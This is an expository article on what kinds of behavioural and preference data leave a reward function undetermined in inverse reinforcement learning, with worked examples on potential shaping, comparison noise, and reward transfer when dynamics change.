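# Using Reward Unidentifiability Results to Design Preference Data and Queries

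## What does it mean that behaviour does not identify a reward?

Reward learning means inferring what a person wants from their actions or from their answers to questions about their preferences. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the person could take. Engineers use reward learning when they cannot write such a function by hand. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, a Google Maps project. Its developers inferred from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. They used the result to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

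More trips would make such an estimate more precise, but they would not answer every question about it, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same trips. For several common kinds of data, theorems now show which reward functions even unlimited data cannot distinguish. These unidentifiability results are usually read as limits on what anyone can learn, but they may also help someone decide what data to collect, which questions to ask people and which assumptions to write down.

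### Basic vocabulary

The theorems concern an idealised person who moves through a world in steps. At each step the world is in some state (a place, a stage of a job, a position on a board) and the person takes an action. The dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. A terminal state ends the process, and the person receives no reward after it. The states, actions, dynamics and starting point make up the environment.

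Rewards that come later count for less. A discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay, and the return of a route is the sum of its discounted rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and landing in s′. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

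Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer a reward from observed behaviour, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which looks for a good policy given a reward. IRL needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's actions depend on their reward. The simplest model is that the person always acts optimally. A common relaxation is that the person is Boltzmann-rational, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). An action's value is the return the person can expect after taking it and choosing well from then on, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

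In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat any data source as a function that maps a reward to what a learner would see with unlimited data, such as a policy or a ranking of routes. If two rewards give the same output, no amount of that data can distinguish them, and the reward is only partially identifiable from that source. The feasible set is the set of rewards consistent with the feedback so far. An invariance is a change to the reward that leaves the output unchanged, so a complete list of invariances describes the feasible set that remains with unlimited data.

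The simplest example of this ambiguity is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal for it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, so it fits any behaviour if we assume the person acts optimally. A Boltzmann-rational model usually rules it out, because under that model a person with this reward would choose actions at random, and most people don't.

### Potential shaping

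Another family of ties is much harder to get rid of. Assign an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, with zero for terminal states. Potential shaping replaces the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each step adds the discounted potential of the next state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the current state. Nearly all of these terms cancel along a route. For example, the first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts Φ(s₁), which becomes −γΦ(s₁) after discounting. The only term left is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The returns of all routes from the same state therefore change by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

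Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reach the same conclusion through action values. Subtracting Φ(s) from the optimal value of every action in state s under the original reward gives values that satisfy the equation defining optimal values under the shaped reward. The values of any policy shift in the same way, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies.

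Noise in a person's choices does not make the reward identifiable. Kang (2026) gives a short argument for this in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, assuming the person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Adding the same constant to every action's value in a state multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, so the choice probabilities do not change.

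### Two rewards, one pattern of behaviour

A small numerical example shows how two rewards can fit the same behaviour equally well. A person starts at A and can walk to a terminal exit T either directly or through a room B. The discount is 0.9. The rival reward adds potential-based shaping to the true reward, with a potential of 10 at B and zero at A and T.

| Step | True reward | Shaping term | Rival reward |
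|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| B to T | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| A to T | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 5 |

The route through B returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the true reward and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the rival reward. The direct route returns 5 under both.

No demonstration or comparison of complete routes can distinguish the two rewards. Under either reward, an optimal person goes through B, and a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 does so with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁵), about 98.2 per cent. Someone asked to compare the two complete routes prefers the one through B by the same margin under both rewards, and even someone who could put an exact value on each route would answer 9 and 5 in both cases.

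Yet the two rewards describe different people. The first wants to leave by way of B, like a courier who collects a parcel there and is paid at the exit. The second likes being in B and gets nothing from what follows. They behave identically in the building as it stands, but Rawat and Rust stress that this can change as soon as the dynamics do, because rewards that agree on all behaviour in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another.

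### Three sources of ignorance

A learner who is unsure about someone's reward may simply have too little data. Suppose β = 1 and the learner knows everything about the true reward except whether the direct exit is worth 5 or 8 to the person. If it is worth 5, the person goes through B on 98 per cent of walks, and if it is worth 8, on 73 per cent. Three walks would all pass through B 95 per cent of the time in the first case and 39 per cent in the second, so seeing three such walks would leave the learner unsure, but a few hundred walks would leave almost no doubt.

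The tie between the true reward and its rival is structural, meaning that the two fit equally well even when the behavioural model and the choice probabilities are known exactly. Counting unknowns shows how much of the reward behaviour leaves undetermined. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions in each, a reward that depends only on the state and the action consists of 40 numbers. Choice probabilities in a state must sum to one, so each state supplies only three free numbers, 30 in all. Rawat and Rust make this count in general form, and the shortfall is always one number per state, which is also how many numbers make up a potential.

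Kang restates a theorem that, for this softmax form of choice with known dynamics and discount, two such rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping. (Kang writes the potential with the opposite sign, but this makes no difference because the potential is arbitrary.) Data of the same kind, however rich, therefore leaves the whole family of rewards related by shaping in the feasible set.

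The reward is even harder to identify when the behavioural model is also unknown. The figure of 98.2 per cent assumed β = 1. If every number in the true reward is halved, the two routes return 4.5 and 2.5, and with β = 2 the person still goes through B on 98.2 per cent of walks. Someone who cares half as much and chooses twice as reliably therefore behaves identically. So does someone who wants the exact opposite and systematically picks the option that is worse by their own standards. This last case is an example of a more general problem with unknown planners, the procedures by which people turn what they want into what they do.

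More data of the same kind can resolve only the shortage of data. This is easy to miss in practice because estimates tighten as a dataset grows, but they tighten around whatever the assumed behavioural model and the structural tie allow. Resolving a structural tie requires a different kind of data, interpreted with the same model. Resolving doubt about the model requires some premise or evidence about how the person chooses, which further choices interpreted through the same doubtful model do not supply.

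### Early history

Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem to machine learning researchers in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Russell had already observed that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) published the theorem on shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, with the different aim of making reinforcement learning faster. Practitioners often add extra rewards to guide a learning agent, but these can teach it the wrong behaviour. Klassen quotes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. A bonus built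 from a potential avoids this problem. Without discounting, such bonuses add up to zero around any loop.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive constant may produce suboptimal policies. In IRL, however, the learner often knows the environment, and in a particular environment other changes can also leave the optimal policies unchanged. The additions that a reward designer can make safely are also ones that someone trying to recover a reward from optimal behaviour cannot rule out.

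In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the set of all rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. They called the size of this set degeneracy and identified it as a key issue. To choose from the set, they used a heuristic that favours rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from alternative policies. A computer can solve the resulting problem efficiently, but there is no guarantee that the chosen reward is the person's own.

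Economists had met the same obstacle earlier. In dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that dates back to John Rust's work in the 1980s, analysts observe people making repeated decisions, such as when to replace a bus engine, and infer their preferences. They attribute apparent randomness in these decisions to shocks that only the decision-maker sees. Machine learning researchers have mostly attributed it to a built-in taste for varied behaviour. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the two accounts give identical choice probabilities, so data on states and actions cannot distinguish them. The parallel was visible from the outset, as the reference list of *Learning agents for uncertain environments (extended abstract)* includes a paper by Rust and one by the economist Thomas Sargent.

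Rust had shown by 1994 that choices alone do not determine preferences, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out in 2002 what remains undetermined. Econometricians usually deal with this by assuming that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In the example above, an analyst who correctly sets the reward for the direct exit to 5 but wrongly sets the reward for the step from B to T to 0 will recover a reward of 9 for entering B. This is the rival reward, which fits the behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason.

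### From a list of ties to a choice of data

Choosing by heuristic and fixing an anchor both reduce the feasible set to a single reward, but they make that final selection without using the data. Skalse and colleagues instead adopt the econometrician Charles Manski's approach of stating the assumptions and then describing every possibility that remains under them. They also point out that not knowing which reward is correct may be harmless if every remaining reward leads to the same result in the intended use.

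Such a description also helps in choosing what data to collect. If the only rewards left are shaped versions of one another, more data can help tell them apart only if shaping would change that data. Shaping doesn't change comparisons between complete routes from A, because the potentials cancel along the way, but it can change comparisons between single steps. For example, the person could be asked whether they prefer the step from A to B, with nothing to follow, or the step from A to T. The true reward gives 0 for the step to B and 5 for the step to T, while the rival gives 9 and 5, so one reliable answer tells the two rewards apart, which a million walks could not do. Watching the person in a second environment with different dynamics can also work, under conditions that Cao and colleagues specify.

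The single-step question works only if the behavioural model is right that the person ignores what comes after the step. A courier who thinks ahead to the fee at the exit will answer that B is better, and a learner who takes the answer literally will conclude that the courier likes the room itself.

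## What does each kind of feedback leave undetermined?

Potential shaping is only one of the changes to a reward that can leave the data unchanged, and these changes differ between kinds of data. Skalse and colleagues identified them for most of the data used in reward learning, from observed policies to comparisons between routes. They treat a data source as a function of the reward, which groups together all rewards that produce the same output. Even unlimited data can only identify the group that contains the true reward, not which reward in that group is the true one.

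The groups also make it possible to compare sources. Write f(R) for the output of source f when the reward is R. Source f is no more ambiguous than source g if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In other words, any two rewards that give the same output under f also give the same output under g. This holds whenever a learner could compute g's output from f's. For example, anyone who has the exact return of every route can work out which of two routes is better, so a ranking of routes never determines more about the reward than the returns do. Some pairs of sources can't be ordered this way, because each distinguishes rewards that the other doesn't.

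### The changes that data can miss

The results involve several kinds of change besides shaping. To illustrate them, suppose room B in the earlier example also has a lift, which takes the person to the roof or the basement with equal probability. The walk ends at either place.

S′-redistribution (S′ stands for the next state) changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average the same:

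E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)] for every state s and action a.

If a lift is equally likely to take you to the roof or the basement, and arriving on the roof is worth 6 and arriving in the basement is worth 0, taking the lift is worth 3 on average. It is still worth 3 if the two values are swapped, so someone who loves the roof and someone who loves the basement have equally good reason to take it.

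An optimality-preserving transformation is any change that keeps the same set of best actions in every state. Formally, there must be a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γ Ψ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under R₁. Ψ(s) is then the best return available from s under the new reward. In the building, the route through B returns 9, so the reward for the direct exit could be 5, 8 or minus a million without changing which way an optimal person goes.

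Masking lets the reward vary freely on some set of steps. The set may contain impossible steps, which the dynamics rule out, such as going from A to the roof when no stairs connect them. A wider mask covers all unreachable steps, which include the impossible ones and any others that no route from the start reaches, such as crossing a storeroom that nobody can enter.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, such as doubling them all. A zero-preserving monotonic transformation only has to keep the order of the single-step rewards and leave zero at zero, so it can change their relative sizes, for instance by turning 0, 5 and 10 into 0, 1 and 10.

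Shaping can reverse a comparison between routes that start in different places. If a building has two entrances, for example, a potential of 3 at one and 0 at the other lowers the return of every route from the first entrance by 3 and leaves the other routes' returns unchanged. Requiring the same potential k at every starting state prevents this. Skalse and colleagues call such shaping k-initial.

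Some of these changes are special cases of others. Shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling all preserve optimality. Masking an impossible step is a form of S′-redistribution, since a result with probability zero does not affect the average.

### The catalogue

| Unlimited data of this kind | reveals | and leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | The best actions in each state | All optimality-preserving transformations |
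| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy | Differences in value between actions in the same state | Shaping; S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of routes | The reward of every possible step | Impossible steps |
| Exact returns of complete routes | The return of each route | Shaping with potential zero at every start; unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete routes | Differences in return | k-initial shaping; unreachable steps |
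| Choices between lotteries over complete routes | Relative sizes of differences in return | k-initial shaping; positive scaling; unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | A ranking of fragments | Positive scaling; impossible steps; in some environments, other zero-preserving monotonic transformations |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete routes | A ranking of complete routes | At least k-initial shaping, positive scaling and unreachable steps |

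### Watching what people do

A person who always acts optimally reveals which actions are best but not how much better they are. The theorem for this case assumes that the person takes every optimal action some of the time, so any action they never take must be worse. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere unless the person takes every available action. Without the assumption, an action the person never takes might be as good as the ones they do take, so a reward of zero everywhere is possible. A learner who makes the assumption wrongly may treat some equally good actions as inferior, but will not mistake a bad action for a good one.

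In practice the learner sees routes rather than a complete policy, and a person acting optimally may never visit much of the environment. Suppose a corridor leads off A and nobody takes it. The rewards further along the corridor could be enormous, as long as the penalty for entering it is large enough to cancel them.

Boltzmann-rational behaviour contains more. For two actions a and b in the same state, the choice probabilities π satisfy

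log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)],

where Q is the value of an action. In the building, with β = 1, the person goes through B on 98.2 per cent of walks. The logarithm of 98.2/1.8 is 4, which is the gap between the two returns of 9 and 5. An optimal policy shows only that this gap is positive.

The policy contains information only about these differences between actions in the same state. Adding the same number to every action's value in a state doesn't change the differences, so the policy leaves shaping undetermined. It also leaves S′-redistribution undetermined, because an action's value depends only on the average reward over its possible results. Skalse and colleagues prove that nothing else is undetermined. They find the same two invariances for maximum causal entropy policies, in which the person maximises the return plus a bonus for varied choices.

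The theorem that Kang restates includes only shaping because it concerns rewards that depend only on the state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier work restricted rewards in similar ways. Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, and Cao and colleagues on the state and action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, S′-redistribution becomes another source of ambiguity.

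Leaving the next state out of the reward is usually harmless when specifying a task, because the designer can add states to carry the missing information. But it is a substantive assumption when inferring a reward, because the data may not record those extra states. For example, it assumes that after a person presses the lift button, arriving on the roof and arriving in the basement earn the same reward for that step. This restriction removes S′-redistribution from the list and may remove some forms of shaping, but usually not all of them.

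### Asking people to compare

Many reward learning systems show people two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. The standard model of the answers is again a Boltzmann one. If the two pieces have returns G₁ and G₂, the person picks the second with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

The pieces may be complete routes or fragments, which are unbroken stretches of a route. A fragment can be as short as one step, and the theory also allows an empty fragment with no steps and a return of zero. Comparing a single step with the empty fragment is enough to recover that step's reward. If the person picks the step with probability p, then

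R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)).

With β = 1, a step that the person prefers to nothing 73 per cent of the time has a reward of 1, and a step that they prefer to nothing 88 per cent of the time has a reward of 2. The reward of every step that can occur can be calculated this way, so noisy comparisons of fragments leave only the rewards of impossible steps undetermined, which is less than any other source in the catalogue leaves.

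Without comparisons to the empty fragment, the data may not determine the optimal route. Suppose the person compares the three steps of the original building with one another but never with the empty fragment. Subtracting 5 from each reward makes going from A to B worth −5, going from B to T worth 5 and the direct exit worth 0. No comparison between two steps changes, because the 5 cancels. But the route through B now returns −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5, which is less than the 0 for the direct exit, so the optimal route changes. Real questionnaires are more likely to show two clips than a clip and a blank screen. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens in general when fragments must have some minimum or maximum length.

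Their result also assumes that people judge a fragment by the rewards inside it, but the courier who thinks ahead to the fee at the exit does not. In a rival model, people judge a fragment by how far its choices fall short of the best ones available. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) credits Knox and colleagues (2024) with finding that this rival has better identifiability properties. Any advantage must come from narrower data than Skalse and colleagues allow, or from a different kind of noise, because under their assumptions the usual model already determines the reward of every possible step.

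When people compare only complete routes, the learner can compare every route with one reference route and recover all the differences in return, but not the reference route's own return. The comparisons also can't rule out potential shaping, because its terms cancel along each route except for the potential at the starting state, which is the same for all starting states. An exact score for every route would add only the reference route's return, which forces that shared potential to be zero. Under this model, asking people for numerical scores instead of choices therefore gains very little once there is enough data.

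Comparisons of complete routes remove the ambiguity caused by S′-redistribution. A route that ends on the roof and a route that ends in the basement are separate items, so a person who loves the roof can choose the first over the second. Watching the same person press the lift button would never reveal that preference, however many times they pressed it.

### Why mistakes carry information

Noisy comparisons leave less undetermined than noiseless ones, which reveal only the order of the options. A person who sometimes chooses the worse option does so more often when the two are close in reward, so the rate of mistakes measures the size of the difference.

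A complete and perfectly accurate ranking of outcomes can leave a person's choices between gambles undetermined. Suppose there are three one-step routes, each ending in a different outcome. The worst outcome is worth 0, the best is worth 10, and the middle one is worth either 4 or 6. A person who never errs ranks the three in the same way whichever number is right. But a coin toss between the best and the worst is worth 5, so if the person can choose between the toss and the middle outcome for certain, they take the toss if the middle outcome is worth 4 and refuse it if the middle outcome is worth 6.

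Suppose instead that the person compares the outcomes with β = 0.5. The table shows how often they give the right answer to each question.

| Question | Middle outcome worth 4 | Middle outcome worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best or middle? | 95.3% | 88.1% |
| Middle or worst? | 88.1% | 95.3% |

If the learner asks each question a hundred times, it should see about 5 mistakes on one and about 12 on the other. The question with more mistakes shows which end of the scale the middle outcome is closer to, even if the learner does not know β. When the middle outcome is worth 4, the log odds are 3 and 2, which place it two fifths of the way up from the worst outcome to the best. Changing β multiplies both log odds by the same factor, so it does not change that fraction. An unknown β therefore leaves only the overall scale undetermined, which does not affect the choice about the coin toss.

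The method works badly with people who rarely make mistakes. With β = 2, such a person would wrongly prefer the middle outcome to the best about 6 times in a million if the middle outcome is worth 4, and about 335 times in a million if it is worth 6. The theorem still counts this as a difference that unlimited data will reveal, but in practice nobody will repeat the question often enough to detect it.

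The learner can get the same information without relying on mistakes by asking about lotteries. It can vary the chance of the best outcome until the person is indifferent between the lottery and the middle outcome. This happens at 40 per cent if the middle outcome is worth 4 and at 60 per cent if it is worth 6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such choices determine a person's utilities except for their scale and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues translate this result to rewards, which are determined except for positive scaling, k-initial shaping (which corresponds to the added constant) and the rewards of unreachable steps, which no route contains. The method assumes that people choose between lotteries by their average return, but Skalse and Abate note that people are often sensitive to risk.

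In some environments, a noiseless ranking of fragments can determine the relative sizes of rewards as well as their order. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a single state with two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 1 + γ. Taking the more valuable action once is worth exactly as much as taking the other action twice, because the second reward is discounted by γ. If a person reports this tie, the ratio between the two rewards is fixed and only their overall scale is undetermined. The three outcomes above don't allow such a comparison, because each route ends after one step and so never adds rewards together.

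*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for language models. No algorithm can always select the available model that a person prefers overall, however many comparisons between pairs of answers it is given. Choosing between models requires knowing how much better performance on one prompt makes up for worse performance on another, and a ranking of the answers to each prompt does not contain this information. As with the coin toss, such rankings cannot determine whether the person prefers a model that gives middling answers to everything or one that gives excellent answers to half the prompts and terrible answers to the rest.

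The paper applies its result to reinforcement learning from human feedback in general, but the theorem assumes that each answer gives the person's true preference. If people made Boltzmann mistakes with the same β on every prompt, their error rates could in principle reveal the missing trade-offs. The disagreement between the two results depends on whether the mistakes in real preference data carry that information.

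### When the noise has another form

People's error rates may not depend on what is at stake. If people answered one question in ten wrongly whatever the stakes, every figure in the table would be 90 per cent, and the data would contain nothing beyond the ranking. Skalse and colleagues say that their result relies very heavily on the precise structure of the noise and that many other kinds of noise lack this property.

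Mistakes may also depend on more than the size of the difference. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which the perceived value of each answer follows a bell curve with its own mean and spread. Even with unlimited comparisons, at least two changes remain possible: adding a constant to all the means, and multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number. The paper rules out both by adding data on the probability that an answer's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. These two probabilities determine the mean and spread for each answer.

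With a freer noise model, comparisons can lose all their information about the reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets each pair of options have its own level of attention, which controls how much the reward matters to the choice, and its own default, a lean towards one option that has nothing to do with the reward. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the observed odds in favour of option 1 over option 2. For any rewards v₁ and v₂ and any attention β, the default

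η = ℓ − β(v₁ − v₂)

fits the data perfectly. In the example of the three outcomes, when the middle one is worth 4, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the best outcome over the middle one is 3. A learner who insisted that the "best" outcome is worth 0 and the middle one 10 could explain this with an attention of 0.5 and a default of 8 towards the "best" outcome. This is far-fetched, but no number of comparisons would refute it. The information about sizes comes from the comparisons and the noise model together, and a learner who relies on it needs some independent reason to believe the model.

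### How the sources rank

Under the standard noise model, most of the sources can be ordered from most to least informative. A learner could compute the exact returns of complete routes from noisy comparisons of fragments. Those returns are enough to predict noisy comparisons of complete routes, which are enough to predict choices between lotteries. The lottery choices determine a noiseless ranking of complete routes. Each step loses information. For example, going from noisy comparisons to lotteries loses the scale of the returns, and going from lotteries to a ranking can lose the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

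Noisy comparisons of complete routes are enough to predict how a Boltzmann-rational person with a given β would move through the same environment. Choices between lotteries are not enough, because that person's behaviour depends on the scale of the reward, which these choices don't reveal. Lottery choices are enough to predict the routes of an optimal person, who takes the same actions if every reward doubles.

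Some sources cannot be ranked by how ambiguous they are. S′-redistribution preserves the values of individual actions but can change the exact returns of complete routes, while certain kinds of shaping change the action values and preserve the returns. A learner with both sources can therefore exclude rewards that either one alone would leave in the feasible set. Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds for any two sources that cannot be ranked, though they add that most sources appear to have similar ambiguities within a single environment.

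### Limits of the catalogue and later extensions

The catalogue covers finite environments with unlimited data, and it assumes that people behave exactly as the chosen model describes. Skalse and colleagues do not expect real people to fit the model perfectly. They show that noiseless comparisons of complete routes can never rule out the changes in the table, and that in some environments they cannot rule out certain other changes either. The full list of these changes was unknown when they published.

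They also assume that each step has one fixed reward. If the reward is random, every kind of data in the catalogue depends only on the average reward, so a guaranteed reward of 5 is indistinguishable from an even chance of 0 or 10. This may matter to someone who cares about risk, but not when the learner only wants to maximise the average return.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) removes the restriction to finite environments for one kind of data, so the result covers continuous quantities such as position and speed. The paper considers a person who acts for a fixed number of steps and values varied choices, as in the maximum causal entropy model. The person's reward depends on the state, the action and the time. Two rewards then produce the same distribution of routes if and only if they differ only by shaping and by changes in places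 the person visits with probability zero. Since the reward does not depend on the next state, S′-redistribution does not arise, and the shaping term uses the average potential of the next state.

The places with probability zero correspond to the unreachable steps in a finite environment. In a continuous space they can include any single point, so the reward for standing exactly 2 metres from a wall may be impossible to determine, although the usual constraints still apply to the reward for standing between 1.9 and 2.1 metres away. The same places have probability zero under every reward, because a person of this kind never rules out an available action completely. The analyst can therefore identify the places the data will miss without knowing the reward.

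Their result becomes more practical when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time, tolls and change in height. The learner then needs only the weights, but some combinations of weights may have no effect on behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these combinations are the directions in which the best achievable value does not curve as the weights change. A matrix measures this curvature, and its flat directions are the same whatever the weights are. Anyone who knows the features and the dynamics can therefore calculate, before observing any routes, which combinations will stay undetermined.

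For example, suppose that one feature of the reward is change in height, which counts each metre climbed as plus one and each metre descended as minus one, and that every route ends at the same height. All routes from a given starting point then have the same total for this feature, so no number of routes will reveal its weight. If metres climbed and metres descended each have their own weight, and some routes climb more than others, behaviour can reveal the sum of the two weights but not each one separately, because every extra metre climbed comes with an extra metre descended.

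Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound how much data the learner needs to estimate the weights that behaviour does determine. Once there are enough routes, the squared error of the estimated weights shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of routes. They measure this error with the same matrix, so errors in directions that are almost flat count for little. The estimate of a weight that barely affects which way people go can therefore still be far off after thousands of routes.

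## When does the remaining ambiguity change a decision?

A learner that cannot tell two rewards apart may not need to, because both may lead to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues turn this idea into a test. As before, f(R) stands for the unlimited data that a source would supply if the person's reward were R. Let g(R) be the result that someone wants from the reward, such as a policy for a robot. The data are sufficient for that use if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

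f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The remaining ambiguity doesn't affect a use of the reward if every change to the reward that leaves the data the same also leaves the result of that use the same. This is the relation we used to rank the data sources, except that it now compares a data source with a use instead of with a second source.

Suppose a robot will act on the learned reward in the building from the earlier example. The true reward gives 10 for leaving from B, and the rival gives 9 for entering B. The robot goes through B under either reward and earns a true return of 9, so the ambiguity between the two rewards doesn't lower its return.

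Most of the sources in the catalogue pass the test if the robot needs an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. The sources that pass include exact returns, noisy comparisons, and the routes of optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy people. Noiseless comparisons of fragments can fail the test because they may reveal only the order of the rewards, which was not enough to decide about the coin toss in the previous section.

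The result also depends on how well the robot plans. Suppose A also has a window, and climbing out of it is worth −100. Someone who always acts optimally goes through B and never reveals how the other two options compare. A reward learned from this person could therefore assign 8 to the window and −100 to the direct exit. A robot that finds the best route still goes through B, but one that takes the second-best route climbs out of the window. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the ranking of all policies may be prudent, since practical algorithms often miss the best one. Shaping preserves this ranking, so it remains harmless even when the robot plans badly.

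### Shutting a door

Suppose someone locks the door from B to T, and B now leads only to a dead end that is worth nothing to the person. Nobody could take the step from B to the dead end while the learner was gathering data, so the learner has no information about that step and gives it a reward of 0.

| | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 9 |
| B to the dead end | 0 | 0 |
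| Return through B | 0 | 9 |
| Return by the direct exit | 5 | 5 |

A robot that learned the rival reward enters B and earns 0, when leaving directly would have earned 5. Its regret, the true return it loses by acting on the wrong reward, is 5.

This loss occurs because the learner did not apply the same potential to the new step. If it had, the step's reward would have been 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, and the route through B would return 9 − 9 = 0, as it does under the true reward. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell guarantees this agreement under any dynamics, provided that the shaping covers every step, including steps that are currently impossible. But the learner cannot work out the correction, because it does not know which potential separates its reward from the true one, and any reward for the new step fits the old data equally well.

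### When the dynamics change slightly

Even a small change in the dynamics can have a large effect. Skalse and colleagues prove a theorem about learning a reward under dynamics τ₁ and using it under dynamics τ₂. Choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action. Some reward R₂ then differs from the true reward only by S′-redistribution under τ₁, and satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = L(s, a) under τ₂

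for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ. If the data cannot rule out S′-redistribution, they therefore place no constraint on the average reward of any action whose results have changed.

The lift from the previous section shows why. In the old building, taking it was worth 3, the average of 6 for the roof and 0 for the basement. In a new building, it goes to the roof 60 per cent of the time, so taking it is worth 3.6. Suppose the learner instead values the roof at 488 and the basement at −482. These values also average 3 in the old building, so they fit the person's behaviour perfectly, but they average 100 in the new one. The learner could find values that give any other average in the new building by solving two equations, one for each building, in two unknowns. The general proof works the same way, and a solution always exists because the two sets of probabilities differ.

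The theorem covers every data source that a learner could compute from action values, including optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy policies. The setting is common, since engineers often train robots in simulators whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world's.

Comparisons of complete routes avoid the problem with the lift because they rule out S′-redistribution. The problem with the locked door remains, since these comparisons do not rule out shaping. Noisy comparisons of fragments would reveal that entering B is worth 0, but they could not reveal the reward for reaching the dead end while the dead end is still unreachable.

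The theorem also allows rewards of any size. If both destinations of the lift are worth between 0 and 6, then taking the lift in the new building must be worth between 2.4 and 3.6. A credible limit on the size of rewards can therefore make a small change in dynamics fairly harmless. It helps much less when the change makes a new destination possible, because the reward for going there could be anything within the limit.

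### If the reward ignores the next state

The theorem no longer applies if the reward depends only on the state and the action, a restriction that removes S′-redistribution but usually not all shaping. A rival reward can still add γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s) to the true one, with the average taken under the old dynamics. For this to be harmless in the new environment, the average would have to be the one under the new dynamics. The rival's reward for each state and action is therefore wrong by

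γ (E[Φ(S′)] under τ₁ − E[Φ(S′)] under τ₂).

These errors all come from the same potential, which has one number per state. With 10 states and 4 actions, 10 numbers determine the errors for all 40 state-action pairs. Under the transfer theorem, each of the 40 could instead be wrong by a different, arbitrary amount. A potential that is the same in every state causes no error if the process never ends, because shaping then only adds a constant to every reward, which does not affect the best policy under any dynamics.

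The remaining errors can still change the decision. Suppose someone blocks the way from A to B, so the action that led to B now leads to a dead end. The rival still gives 9 for that action, so the robot chooses it over the direct exit and loses 5.

If the door from B to T is locked instead, ignoring the next state leads to a different mistake. Every reward that ignores the next state and fits the old behaviour gives the same return for going on from B as before, wherever that leads. Under all of these rewards, the route through B is worth 4 more than the direct exit, so the robot goes through B and earns nothing. The restriction removes the ambiguity only by assuming that the person gets the same reward for trying a locked door as for leaving the building.

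### How much can the ambiguity cost?

The sufficiency test gives a yes or no answer, even when a wrong decision would cost very little. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object to this, and also to the difficulty of checking the condition for anything but simple data and uses. They give an example with three actions and two candidate rewards:

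| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second reward | 1 − Δ | 1 | 0 |

The two rewards have different best actions, so the data fail the test. But someone who takes action 1 loses at most Δ, which could be a thousandth or less.

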